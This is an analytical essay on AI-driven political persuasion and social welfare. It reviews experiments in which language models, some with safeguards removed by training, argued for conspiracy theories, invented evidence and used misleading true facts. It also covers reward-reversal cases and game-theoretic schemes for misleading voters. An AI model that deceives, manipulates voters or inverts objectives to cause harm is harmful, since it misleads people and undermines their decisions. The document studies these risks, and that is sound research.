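Participants scored earlier statements from 1 to 7 for quality and for agreement. The researchers trained the writing model on high-quality statements, whether or not people agreed with them, to get candidates with a range of stances. They trained the reward model on the agreement scores.

Participants preferred the finished system's statements to those of simpler prompted models more than 70 per cent of the time, and they preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65 per cent of the time. In 41 per cent of rounds on questions that had split a group, everyone at least mildly agreed with one of the system's statements. The system also fitted its statements to the people in each group. When the researchers left someone's opinion out of the input, that person's agreement was about half a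 point lower than that of the people whose opinions were included.

The formula in the third step came from welfare economics:

group score = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Each u is one person's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α, which is zero or higher, sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the group score is the plain average. As α grows, the least satisfied person counts for more, and the group score approaches the lowest individual score. At α = 1 the formula needs a separate version, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root. Bakker and colleagues used the average in their main system, but because the formula only ranks finished candidates, they could change it without retraining the model that writes them.

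Suppose the town uses such a system to write a statement on the road charge. Group A consists of people who live in the centre, and group B of commuters who drive there. The reward model predicts their agreement with three candidates on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Average | Lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the charge once evening buses are running | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
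| Start the charge now | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Drop the charge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A rule that picks the highest minimum score selects the statement about evening buses. Picking the widest gap between scores instead produces a tie between the other two statements, which split the town. A user who wants to please residents at the commuters' expense can subtract B's score from A's and pick the highest result, which selects "Start the charge now". Reversing the subtraction selects "Drop the charge". All these rules use the same writing model and reward model. No value of α rewards disagreement, so somebody would have to write a new rule, but this would take only one line of arithmetic.

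This reversal is limited because the rule can choose only among the candidates the system has written. If all 16 are conciliatory, even the most divisive will be fairly mild. Bakker and colleagues never tried a divisive rule. When they replaced the average with formulas that gave more weight to dissenters, they found no reliable difference in people's ratings. This may be partly because different formulas can pick the same statement, as in the example, where the statement about evening buses wins on both the average and the minimum.

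Predicting agreement is also different from persuading. The reward model estimates what people will accept given the opinions they already hold. A campaign could use it to find a slogan residents will cheer, but not an argument that would change a commuter's mind. For that, it would need a reward model trained on changes of mind, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built.

Bakker and colleagues did not train their model to take a position, but they warned that a system able to persuade "could learn to present arguments in a manipulative or coercive manner". They also warned that somebody could present a consensus statement as unanimous when a minority had rejected it. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, later tested whether participants could make models that write consensus statements argue for one side. Models without added defences were widely vulnerable,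 especially when opinion was evenly divided, but a combination of defences prevented many of the failures.

### Reversed objectives outside politics

Chemistry provides a well-known similar case. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had a program that designs potential medicines. The program "normally penalizes predicted toxicity and rewards predicted target activity", in the company's words as quoted in *Using Artificial Intelligence Drug Discovery to Design Chemical Weapons*. For a security conference, the company's researchers reversed the penalty so that the program rewarded predicted toxicity instead. They described the result with two outside experts in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022).

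The reversed program took less than six hours to produce deadly designs, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). In *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) reported thousands of candidate weapons, which they described as at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX. These were computer predictions, and anyone with the list would still have to make the substances. But the company needed a good predictor of toxicity to build the safe version, and that predictor made the reversal possible.

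OpenAI once reversed a training objective by accident, as Daniel Ziegler and colleagues described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a model to continue text in ways that people would rate highly when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. Training then pushed the model towards whatever raters liked least. Raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write almost nothing else. Its English stayed fluent because the bug also flipped a second term that normally keeps the text close to ordinary language. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish.

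In both cases, a score that ranked outputs from good to bad could also rank them from bad to good. Reversing the score doesn't work as well for persuasion. Suppose a reward model scores replies by how far they move commuters towards supporting the road charge. The lowest-scoring reply would probably be an insult or a muddle, not a good argument against the charge. A campaign against the charge would instead keep the preference for persuasive replies and change the side they argue for. It could do this without access to the model's code or training, so the reversal is easier than it was for the chemists.

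### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which models argued both for and against the same kind of belief. The research began with a beneficial use, arguing against conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that summary from 0 to 100, then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes in which the model either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated.

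In the original analysis, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in the other. This reduction of about a fifth had not faded two months later. The model also had some success with entrenched political theories, such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election.

Those exact figures need some caution, but the basic finding looks secure. In June 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper after the researchers reported that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still find a reduction of about 20 per cent that lasts two months.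 The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether models could also promote conspiracy theories, running four experiments with 3,996 Americans. This time, participants named a theory they were unsure about, which left room to move them either way. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for or against the theory. The models were allowed to lie in every experiment except the third. After the final measurement, the researchers told participants when a model had deceived them and used another conversation to correct the false claims.

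The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100. It leaves out GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, which mostly refused to argue for the theories.

| Experiment | Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 (818 people) | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
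| 4 (1,272 people across four models) | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about equally effective at arguing for the theories and against them. The margins of error rule out an advantage of more than about 4 points for either side. These experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated subject, but in earlier studies with the same method, people in such groups barely changed their beliefs. In the fourth experiment, the size and direction of the gap varied between models, with Gemini better at arguing against the theories and Claude somewhat better at arguing for them.

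Conspiracy theories are a hard test of the argument that both sides draw on the same ingredients, because one side has much less evidence to use. An automated fact-check rated about 91 per cent of the participants' theories as false. If a model can argue nearly as well for a poorly supported claim as against it, it should have less trouble with the road charge, where each campaign has real facts to use. The comparison is imperfect, since people may hold views about taxes and driving more firmly than a theory they have chosen because they are unsure of it.

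Arguing for the truth also had some advantages that don't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. This may be partly because participants started at 55 on average, which left them more room to move down the scale than up.

The difference was clearer in the fourth experiment, where people wrote practice social media posts. The share willing to post in favour of a theory fell by about 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after a model argued for it. People may be more careful about what they endorse publicly than about what they privately come to believe. After the corrections, people in the first experiment believed the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start.

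### Whether true claims are easier to defend

These experiments also test the most natural objection to the argument, that a false position has fewer good facts to support it. If persuasion depends on facts, a model arguing for the false side should have too few of them and persuade less, even when it argues as well as it can. That would be a limit on the model's capability.

The third experiment supports this objection, but only for a model that keeps to the facts. When told to use accurate claims, GPT-4o was about as good as before at arguing against conspiracy theories, but its effect when arguing for them fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points. This was partly because the model did not promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to. It often started to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell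 by 14 points. The model was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, with an effect of about 7.6 points, or 64 per cent of its earlier effect.

By that calculation, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the lost effect, and failure to follow the instruction for the rest. Costello and colleagues put more weight on the failure to follow instructions. The distinction matters because weaker arguments reflect a limit on what the model can do with accurate material, while failures to follow the instruction reflect both that limit and a tendency not to advocate something the model's own facts contradict.

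The limit does not apply to a campaign willing to lie. When standard GPT-4o had permission to invent evidence, 23 per cent of its checkable claims in favour of a theory were false, compared with 4.5 per cent of its claims against. Readers could not detect this difference well enough to affect the average result. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against, and said they had learned more from the arguments in favour.

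Accuracy does not fully protect an audience either. Costello and colleagues found that, in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, a model arguing for a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. A model can do this through what the researchers call paltering, which means choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, as in the one-sided leaflet for shopkeepers.

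For a contested policy, the objection has less force because both sides have true things to say. The evidence on some factual questions may still favor one side. If every good study predicted less traffic, an honest opponent would struggle to argue that traffic won't fall, but could concede the point and argue about fairness instead. Requiring accuracy would affect which arguments each campaign uses more than whether it has any.

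### Gaps in the training data

A model learns most of its arguments from human-written text. If that text contains many careful defences of one policy and only a few crude ones of its rival, the model may argue better for the first. This would also limit the model's capability, because changing the instructions can't produce an argument that it has not learned and can't work out.

There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. In a study that did not measure persuasion, Gudiño-Rosero built groups of AI agents to stand in for members of the Swiss parliament and had each party's agents write joint statements. These statements covered more of the range of opinion within the parties than official press releases did, but the improvement was greater for parties of the left and centre. Gudiño-Rosero suspects that the agents captured left-wing arguments more accurately than socially conservative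 ones. Alternatively, conservative parties may contain a wider range of positions, which is harder to represent.

A campaign can often fill such a gap by giving the model source material. DeepDebater could search millions of pieces of evidence that debaters had collected for both sides, so it did not rely on what its model had learned in training. The opponents of the road charge could similarly supply the council's accounts, the shopkeepers' letters and their own best speeches, and the model would only need to interpret and arrange them. Supplying documents takes more work than changing a word in an instruction, so switching sides is not quite effortless for an obscure cause. For a well-known dispute, enough published argument probably already exists on each side.

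A lack of material would be harder to overcome if nobody had written the arguments down, which is most likely with new policies and small minorities. For example, people who depend on the centre's one accessible car park may have good reasons to oppose the charge that have never appeared in a newspaper or council report. A model not trained on those reasons might still generate some of them, but its arguments would probably be more generic than those it writes for drivers at large.

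### What a refusal shows about ability

Developers can train a model to refuse to argue one side of a question, and in the conspiracy experiments GPT-5.2 behaved as if its developer had done so. It followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21 per cent of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent, and refused in 16 per cent. People assigned to hear it argue for their theory ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

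Rebutting a claim about chemtrails requires knowing what believers say about them, and much of that knowledge would also help a model argue for the claim. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, three models promoted conspiracy theories in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations and raised belief substantially. A fourth, GPT-5.2, had poor results, probably due mainly to how rarely it promoted the theories rather than to a lack of ability. However, the experiment did not test how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if someone got it to argue for them consistently.

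The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed by further training, and the second used the ordinary product. Both versions tried to promote the theories in 97 per cent of conversations, and the difference between their effects was too small to distinguish from chance. The ordinary safeguards therefore prevented neither the attempts nor their success. The comparison doesn't show how removing safeguards would affect a model that normally refuses, because the ordinary version of GPT-4o rarely refused.

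Training can also unintentionally change how readily a model tries to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about a thousand arguments about harmless topics, excluding every argument in the collection that used deception. They tested the model on simulated users who disagreed with various claims, without telling it to persuade anybody. It tried to win users over to conspiracy theories in 23 per cent of conversations before the training and 59 per cent afterwards.

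The training taught the model to take sides where it had previously given balanced replies, and the model began to do the same on subjects that its training examples had not covered. Chang and colleagues counted the model's attempts to persuade, not whether they changed anyone's beliefs. The rate of attempts barely changed for controversial topics, where it was already 78 per cent, and rose only from 0 to 4 per cent for plainly harmful acts. Even so, a developer who trains a model on honest arguments for good causes cannot assume that it will argue only for those causes.

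## When persuasion lowers social welfare

A model that will argue either side can help either campaign win the vote on the road charge. This matters for social welfare only if one result would leave the town better off than the other. To test whether persuasion lowers welfare, we need a way to measure welfare and compare the policy the town chooses after a campaign with the one it would have chosen without it. The simplest case is a single unopposed campaign, although competition between persuaders can change the result.

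### Two ways to measure welfare

A measure of social welfare needs a rule for combining the welfare of individual people. If u₁ is the first person's welfare, u₂ the second person's and so on, two common rules are:

sum rule: social welfare = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

worst-off rule: social welfare = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

Under the sum rule, which is utilitarian, a point of welfare counts the same whoever receives it, so a large gain for a few people can outweigh small losses for many. Under the worst-off rule, which economists call maximin, a policy is an improvement only if it raises the lowest level of welfare in the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* credits the philosopher John Rawls with getting economists to take this rule seriously, although Rawls applied it to goods such as income and rights rather than to welfare itself.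 The formula that Bakker and colleagues used to rank consensus statements covers both rules.

### Three votes on the road charge

Suppose the town has 100 voters: 30 commuters, 30 shopkeepers and 40 residents. They vote for the charge if they expect to gain from it and against it if they expect to lose. The table gives the true effect on each person of two possible versions of the charge, compared with keeping things as they are.

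| | Each commuter | Each shopkeeper | Each resident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful charge | −10 | −2 | +5 | −160 |
| Beneficial charge | −2 | +1 | +10 | +370 |

If everyone knows these effects, the harmful charge loses 60 votes to 40. Its supporters need 11 more votes, so they send the shopkeepers a leaflet. Each shop would gain 3 points from quicker deliveries and lose 5 from having fewer customers, but the leaflet mentions only the deliveries. If 11 shopkeepers assume it covers all the effects, the charge passes 51 to 49 and the town loses 160 points.

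The 11 misled shopkeepers lose 22 points in total, while the commuters, whom nobody misled, lose 300. A dishonest advert mostly harms the shopper who believes it, but misleading voters in an election mostly harms other people. Commuters have to pay the charge even if they read every leaflet carefully.

The beneficial charge would pass by 70 to 30 if everyone knew its effects. Each shop would lose only 2 points from customers going to the retail park and gain 3 from deliveries. Opponents write to the shopkeepers about the lost customers and leave out the deliveries. If 21 shopkeepers believe they have been told about all the effects, the charge fails by 51 to 49 and the town misses out on 370 points. This campaign is harder to win because opponents have to mislead 70 per cent of the shopkeepers instead of 37 per cent.

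Now suppose that the shopkeepers at first oppose the beneficial charge because they overestimate how many customers they would lose. Without a campaign, it fails by 60 to 40. Its supporters ask a model to write a leaflet that explains the forecasts for both deliveries and customers in terms of a small shop's weekly takings. The leaflet corrects 11 shopkeepers' mistake, so the charge passes by 51 to 49 and the town gains 370 points.

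| Campaign | Vote without it | Vote with it | Change in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads 11 shopkeepers about the harmful charge | 40 for, 60 against | 51 for, 49 against | −160 |
| Misleads 21 shopkeepers about the beneficial charge | 70 for, 30 against | 49 for, 51 against | −370 |
| Corrects 11 shopkeepers' mistake about the beneficial charge | 40 for, 60 against | 51 for, 49 against | +370 |

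All three campaigns pick facts that matter to shopkeepers and present them in shopkeepers' terms. The town gains only when this makes shopkeepers' beliefs more accurate. An experiment that measured only attitude shift would not distinguish the campaign that loses the town 160 points from the one that gains it 370, since 11 shopkeepers change sides in both.

Persuasion can lower total welfare in realistic circumstances, but misleading voters does not always do so. A majority vote gives each voter equal weight, regardless of how much they have at stake. Suppose a charge lowered welfare by 1 point for each of 60 people and raised it by 10 points for each of 40 others. The town would gain 340 points overall, yet fully informed voters would reject the charge by 60 to 40. If a lie won over 11 of the opponents, the charge would pass and total welfare would rise.

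### Persuading someone who knows what the persuader wants

The misled shopkeepers were too trusting, but sceptical voters are not necessarily safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, assumed the most careful reader possible, someone who knows exactly what the persuader wants and draws the right conclusion from every piece of evidence. They showed that a persuader can still gain by choosing what information such a person receives. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

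In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everybody, and with perfect evidence, the judge convicts 30. The prosecutor can do better than that with a less precise investigation. It points to guilt for every guilty defendant, but also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones:

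| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The law requires the prosecutor to report the result honestly. When the evidence points to guilt, the judge correctly calculates a one-half chance of guilt. That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 defendants knowing that only 30 are guilty.

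The mathematics puts only one limit on the prosecutor. The judge's beliefs after the investigation, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the belief beforehand:

(0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.3

The prosecutor therefore cannot raise the judge's average estimate of guilt, but can arrange the evidence so that the judge's belief reaches the threshold for conviction as often as possible and never exceeds it. If the starting probability of guilt is below one half, the highest possible conviction rate is twice that probability.

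The judge is no worse off. Acquitting everybody would have been right in 70 cases out of 100, and the judge is also right in 70 cases after the investigation (40 acquittals and 30 convictions). In general, extra information cannot make a single rational decision-maker worse off on average, because they could always ignore it. But 30 innocent people go to prison, and the judge's score does not include their welfare. Like the commuters, they are harmed by a decision that somebody else made on the evidence provided.

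The argument depends on the prosecutor committing to an investigation beforehand and then being unable to hide or distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption as realistic for prosecutors, whom the US Supreme Court requires to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and for medical trials that researchers must register in advance. A campaign has no such duty and can choose its facts after seeing them all. This freedom works against the campaign when readers are rational, because they trust it less. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader with less power to commit cannot gain more from rational readers than the persuader in their model. A campaign could still gain more from readers who take its leaflets at face value.

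### Persuading a majority

Voters can ignore the evidence, as the judge could, but they are still affected by how other people vote. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows how a politician can exploit this.

Their example has three voters, whom we can imagine as three neighbourhoods voting on a scheme. The scheme will be worth 1.1 points to one neighbourhood and will cost each of the other two 1 point. All three are equally likely to be the winner, and nobody knows which it will be. Each neighbourhood therefore expects to lose 0.3 points on average:

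(1.1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −0.3

With no further information, all three vote against the scheme. If a study revealed the winner, the two losers would outvote it. The politician instead commissions a study that identifies one of the two losers and reveals nothing else. The other two neighbourhoods now each have an even chance of being the winner, so each expects to gain:

(1.1 − 1) / 2 = +0.05

They vote for the scheme, and it passes by two votes to one. Whichever neighbourhood the study names, the scheme passes and the three neighbourhoods together lose 0.9 points. Without the study, the scheme would have failed, and each neighbourhood could expect zero. Once the politician commissions the study, each can expect to lose 0.3, even though the study is accurate and all three read the same report and reason correctly.

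The politician succeeds by exploiting differences among the voters. Each possible result of the study creates a different majority, and each majority votes for a small expected gain at the expense of whoever is left out. Alonso and Câmara prove a general version. Suppose a proposal needs k of n votes, where k is less than n, and a politician designs the public evidence to make approval as likely as possible. Then at most k − 1 voters can be better off than if everyone had voted on what they already believed. In a town of 101 voters where 51 votes win, at least 51 people are no better off. These voters are strictly worse off whenever the politician's best plan needs different majorities for different results. This can happen even when all the voters would agree if they knew the truth.

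If the proposal needs everyone's vote, the evidence can't make anyone worse off on average, because the politician has to satisfy each voter. Stricter voting rules can also push the politician to provide better information. For the road charge, though, a unanimity rule could do more harm than it prevents, because any one of the 30 commuters could block the charge, which would leave that commuter 2 points worse off but is worth 370 points to the town.

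### What private messages add

A campaign that can write to each voter separately can win votes that no public message could win. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters, in which a candidate needs four votes to win. Six of the voters form three pairs. If the candidate wins, the two members of one pair gain half a point each, and the four people in the other pairs lose 1 point each. Only the persuader knows which pair would gain. The seventh voter gains half a point whichever pair it is.

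The candidate cannot win this election with a public message. Because the possible loss is twice the possible gain, voters in a pair support the candidate only if they think their pair has at least a two-thirds chance of being the lucky one. Two pairs cannot both have a two-thirds chance, so the candidate never gets more than three votes.

With private messages, the candidate always wins. The persuader recommends the candidate to the lucky pair, to the seventh voter and to one of the four losers, chosen at random. Over 12 such elections, each of the other six voters is in the lucky pair four times on average and receives a recommendation each time. In the remaining eight, the voter is one of the four losers and receives a recommendation a quarter of the time, which adds two. Four of the six recommendations are therefore good ones, which is exactly the two-thirds the voter needs. All four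 recipients vote for the candidate, and the group loses 2.5 points in every election.

The scheme depends on secrecy. If the voters compared their recommendations, they would see one complete pair, the seventh voter, and one odd person out, and the odd person out would then know to vote the other way. The politician in the neighbourhoods example didn't need secrecy because the possible gain of 1.1 was larger than the possible loss of 1, so a single report could give two neighbourhoods a reason to vote yes. Private messages matter most when the groups' interests conflict too much for a single report to do this.

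The persuader in the seven-voter example has to commit to a known scheme, as the prosecutor did. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) shows that private messages can work without commitment, as long as they are true. In the model, policies lie on a line from −1 to 1, and the current policy is at 0. Left-leaning voters like −0.2 best and right-leaning voters like 0.4 best. A challenger needs the support of both groups, and only the challenger knows where the new policy would fall.

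The challenger cannot win this election with a public advert, because no shared belief about the new policy makes both groups prefer it to the current one. In private, the challenger can tell left-leaning voters that the policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2 and tell right-leaning voters that it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Both statements can be true, and each range is, on average, just attractive enough to win over its audience. If every position is equally likely, the challenger's chance of winning rises from zero to 30 per cent. It rises to about 34 per cent if the right-leaning voters' favourite policy moves out to 0.5, because voters who dislike the current policy more will accept a vaguer alternative.

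Right-leaning voters accept the challenger because the policy might be as far right as 0.8, but the challenger wins only when the policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, the part of their range that suits them least. Averaged over all the challenger's wins, left-leaning voters are as well off as under the current policy, and right-leaning voters are worse off. Titova suggests publishing every advert, so that voters share the same information and can no longer hold such different expectations.

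The voters in this model believe only what the challenger can back up, so the challenger has to use selective evidence rather than empty slogans. Language models may be well suited to this, since instructions to use facts and evidence made them considerably more persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tested whether models can choose what to reveal as skilfully as these theories require. One model tried to change another model's position on claims taken from collections of human debates. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted the other model's position much more than weaker ones did, and they revealed information in roughly the patterns the theory predicts. Training by trial and error made a small Llama model about as persuasive as much larger models. The audience was always a language model,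 although 45 people reviewed transcripts and judged its changes of mind broadly reasonable. The results are good evidence that models can learn selective disclosure, but weaker evidence that it would work on voters.

### False claims, promises, trust and autonomy

The persuaders in these theories never lie, but a campaign that does can mislead even sceptical readers. Shopkeepers who know that a leaflet is one-sided can guess that it leaves out some bad news, but that won't help them spot an invented forecast. A campaign may also spread false claims unintentionally, because the settings that make models more persuasive tend to make them less accurate.

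Incompatible promises can create a majority for a policy that most people would reject if they saw the whole plan. Suppose 30 shopkeepers, 40 residents and 30 other people in a town vote on a charge that would cost each of them 2 points. The revenue will pay for one project, worth 3 points to each member of the group it serves. The campaign privately promises the project to the shopkeepers and, separately, to the residents. Members of both groups expect to gain 1 point each, so the charge passes by 70 to 30. The council then builds the residents' project. The 40 residents gain 1 point each, the other 60 people lose 2 points each, and the town is 80 points worse off overall. If the campaign had publicly promised the project to only one of the groups, the charge would have failed.

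Campaign promises can lower social welfare even when politicians keep them. Bizzotto and Solow (2019), in *Electoral Competition with Strategic Disclosure*, modelled candidates who choose their policies knowing how they can advertise them. When candidates could target small groups, they committed to projects for those groups even if the cost to society exceeded the benefit. Targeting can therefore change which policies candidates propose as well as how people vote on them.

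Lost trust can harm the town in a later vote. Suppose the shopkeepers discover that a leaflet about the harmful charge misled them, and decide to ignore all future leaflets. A few years later, they wrongly oppose a beneficial charge. An honest leaflet would have corrected 11 of them, but they ignore it, and the town misses out on 370 points. A study of the first vote would not count this loss, although the first campaign caused it.

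Persuasion can harm people's autonomy even when the outcome is good. Suppose supporters of the beneficial charge falsely tell the mistaken shopkeepers that the council has guaranteed their takings. Eleven of them change sides, the charge passes, and they are each 1 point better off. The campaign has still used them, because they voted for a reason it made up. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes the difference from the person's point of view. People who change their minds for good reasons understand why they did so and can stand by the new belief, while people who discover they were manipulated feel "played". Neither the sum rule nor the worst-off rule records this harm unless being deceived counts as a loss of welfare in itself.

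### When people disagree about what welfare is

All these totals depend on the town agreeing on how to measure welfare, which is often part of the dispute over a contested policy. Somebody had to put longer bus journeys, lost takings and cleaner air on a single scale to arrive at −10, −2 and +5. The harmful charge has a negative total only if the benefit to each resident is worth less than 9 points. A parent whose child has asthma might put it at 10, in which case the total would be +40 and the leaflet that misled 11 shopkeepers would have raised the town's welfare.

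The result depends on the choice of rule as well as the numbers. The worst-off rule considers people's level of welfare and not just how it changes, so its result also depends on where everyone starts. The table compares the sum rule with the worst-off rule applied twice, once with everyone starting at 100 and once with commuters starting at 110, shopkeepers at 100 and residents at 90.

| Measure | Harmful charge | Beneficial charge |
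|---|---|---|
| Sum | Worse (−160) | Better (+370) |
| Worst off, equal start | Worse (lowest level falls from 100 to 90) | Worse (falls from 100 to 98) |
| Worst off, residents start lowest | Better (rises from 90 to 95) | Better (rises from 90 to 100) |

The names "harmful" and "beneficial" fit the two charges only under the sum rule. Under the worst-off rule, if everyone starts at the same level, both charges are harmful, so the campaign that misled 21 shopkeepers into defeating the second charge did the town good. If residents start out worst off, both charges are improvements under that rule, so the campaign for the first charge did good instead.

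Under each of these measures, however, at least one of the two misleading campaigns leaves the town worse off. Persuasion can therefore lower social welfare whichever measure is used, although the choice of measure affects which campaign did the damage. The case of the three neighbourhoods is even stronger because all of them expect to lose from the politician's study. People who disagree about how to weigh one neighbourhood against another can still agree that the study did harm.

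A different approach is to judge how the town reached its decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between justifying democracy by its outcomes and justifying it by qualities of the method itself, such as fairness. A campaign can likewise be judged by an outcome standard, which is whether it led to a better policy, or by a process standard, which is whether it won votes by giving people reasons they could inspect or by deceiving them.

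In the three votes on the charge, both misleading campaigns fail the process standard and the honest one passes, and nobody has to work out the value of clean air to see this. The standard also makes it harder for campaigners to excuse their own deception. Under an outcome standard, campaigners on either side who are sure they are right about the charge can justify almost any leaflet that helps them win.

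The process standard also has gaps. The politician's study was public and accurate, yet it left everyone worse off. An informed majority can also vote for a policy that benefits it very little and greatly harms a minority. Deciding which omissions are misleading also brings back disagreements about values. A leaflet for shopkeepers clearly ought to mention lost customers, but whether it should also mention effects on children's lungs depends on whether shopkeepers should vote based only on what happens to their shops.

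A process standard is still the better basis for rules that bind both campaigns, because they can accept it without first agreeing about the charge. An outcome standard is more useful for deciding which deceptions deserve the most attention, because by every measure in the table, a lie that decides a close vote matters far more than the same lie in a vote that was never in doubt.

### The reply that persuasion informs voters

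Cheng and You recount two views of persuasion. Critics of propaganda and advertising saw it as a way for elites to manipulate the public. Others, including Anthony Downs and George Stigler, held that it can help people even when the persuader is biased, because self-interested messages can still carry useful information. The honest leaflet about the beneficial charge fits the second view, since its writers wanted to win and did so by correcting a mistake.

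A selective message can still inform a reader who knows how the sender selected it. *Hypertargeting, Limited Attention, and Privacy* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2013) models senders who can mention only some of what they know and pick whatever will appeal most to each person. Suppose a leaflet has room for one of two facts about the charge, each worth anywhere from 0 to 10 points to the reader, and the campaign chooses the better one, which is worth 8. A trusting reader assumes that the other fact is average and worth 5, for a total of 13. A wary reader learns something about the omitted fact too, because it cannot be worth more than 8. It is probably worth about 4, for a total of 12.

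In this model, selective messages benefit consumers if they are wary, if enough firms compete for them, or if firms cannot charge each person a different price. A later version, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2020), similarly finds that privacy laws requiring senders to ask for consent before using personal data help consumers only when they are unwary, competition is weak or lopsided, and firms can charge each person a different price.

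Targeted campaigns can harm voters even though elections have no personal prices. Hoffmann and colleagues find that wary voters can make better use of their votes when candidates send selective messages, but if only some candidates do so, the messages can tilt the result and make each person's vote less likely to decide it. Schipper and Woo also model targeting, in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*. Their conclusions are favourable, but they find that these can break down when candidates face no real competition or when voters have limited ability to reason about politics.

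A single campaign with a language model may fail several of these conditions. Nobody argues against its messages. Readers are unlikely to be wary if they think they are talking to a neutral assistant, or if they don't know that their neighbours received different leaflets. They may also fail to spot invented evidence, as in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

Wariness would not be enough. The three neighbourhoods were fully wary and still lost, because the politician controlled what evidence existed as well as which facts to mention. They would have been safe if somebody else could have commissioned a study that identified the winner. The shopkeepers who wrongly opposed the beneficial charge were lucky that the only campaign had an interest in correcting their mistake.

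## Whether the danger is the same on both political sides

The two campaigns that misled the town's shopkeepers, one for a road charge and one against, each left the town worse off under the sum rule. The result would be the same if the campaigns swapped parties. Real models might still work better for one party than the other, and real voters might be easier to persuade in one direction.

The claim that the danger does not belong to one political side can mean five different things:

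1. Equal wrongness: the same manipulation is equally wrong whichever side commits it.
2. Equal persuasiveness: models move people as far towards one side's positions as towards the other's.
3. Equal willingness: models comply as readily with one side's requests as with the other's.
4. Equal accuracy: models make false claims at the same rate for both sides.
5. Equal use: both sides use the models to the same extent.

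Equal wrongness is a moral claim, so no experiment can refute it. The other four claims are empirical, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. For example, a model might write for anyone who asks and persuade equally well for both parties, but invent twice as many statistics for one of them.

### Swapping the parties

People easily excuse in their own side's campaign what they would condemn in the other's. One test is to describe what a campaign did, swap only the parties, and ask whether the verdict changes. If it does, and nobody can name a relevant difference apart from the party, the verdict was partisan.

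Suppose a council that supports a road charge sends shopkeepers a leaflet under the town's crest that mentions quicker deliveries but not lost customers. A supporter of the charge might call this good communication. Now suppose a council that opposes the charge sends a leaflet under the same crest that mentions only the lost customers. If the supporter calls this leaflet manipulative, they have to say the same of the first, because both present one side as the full picture.

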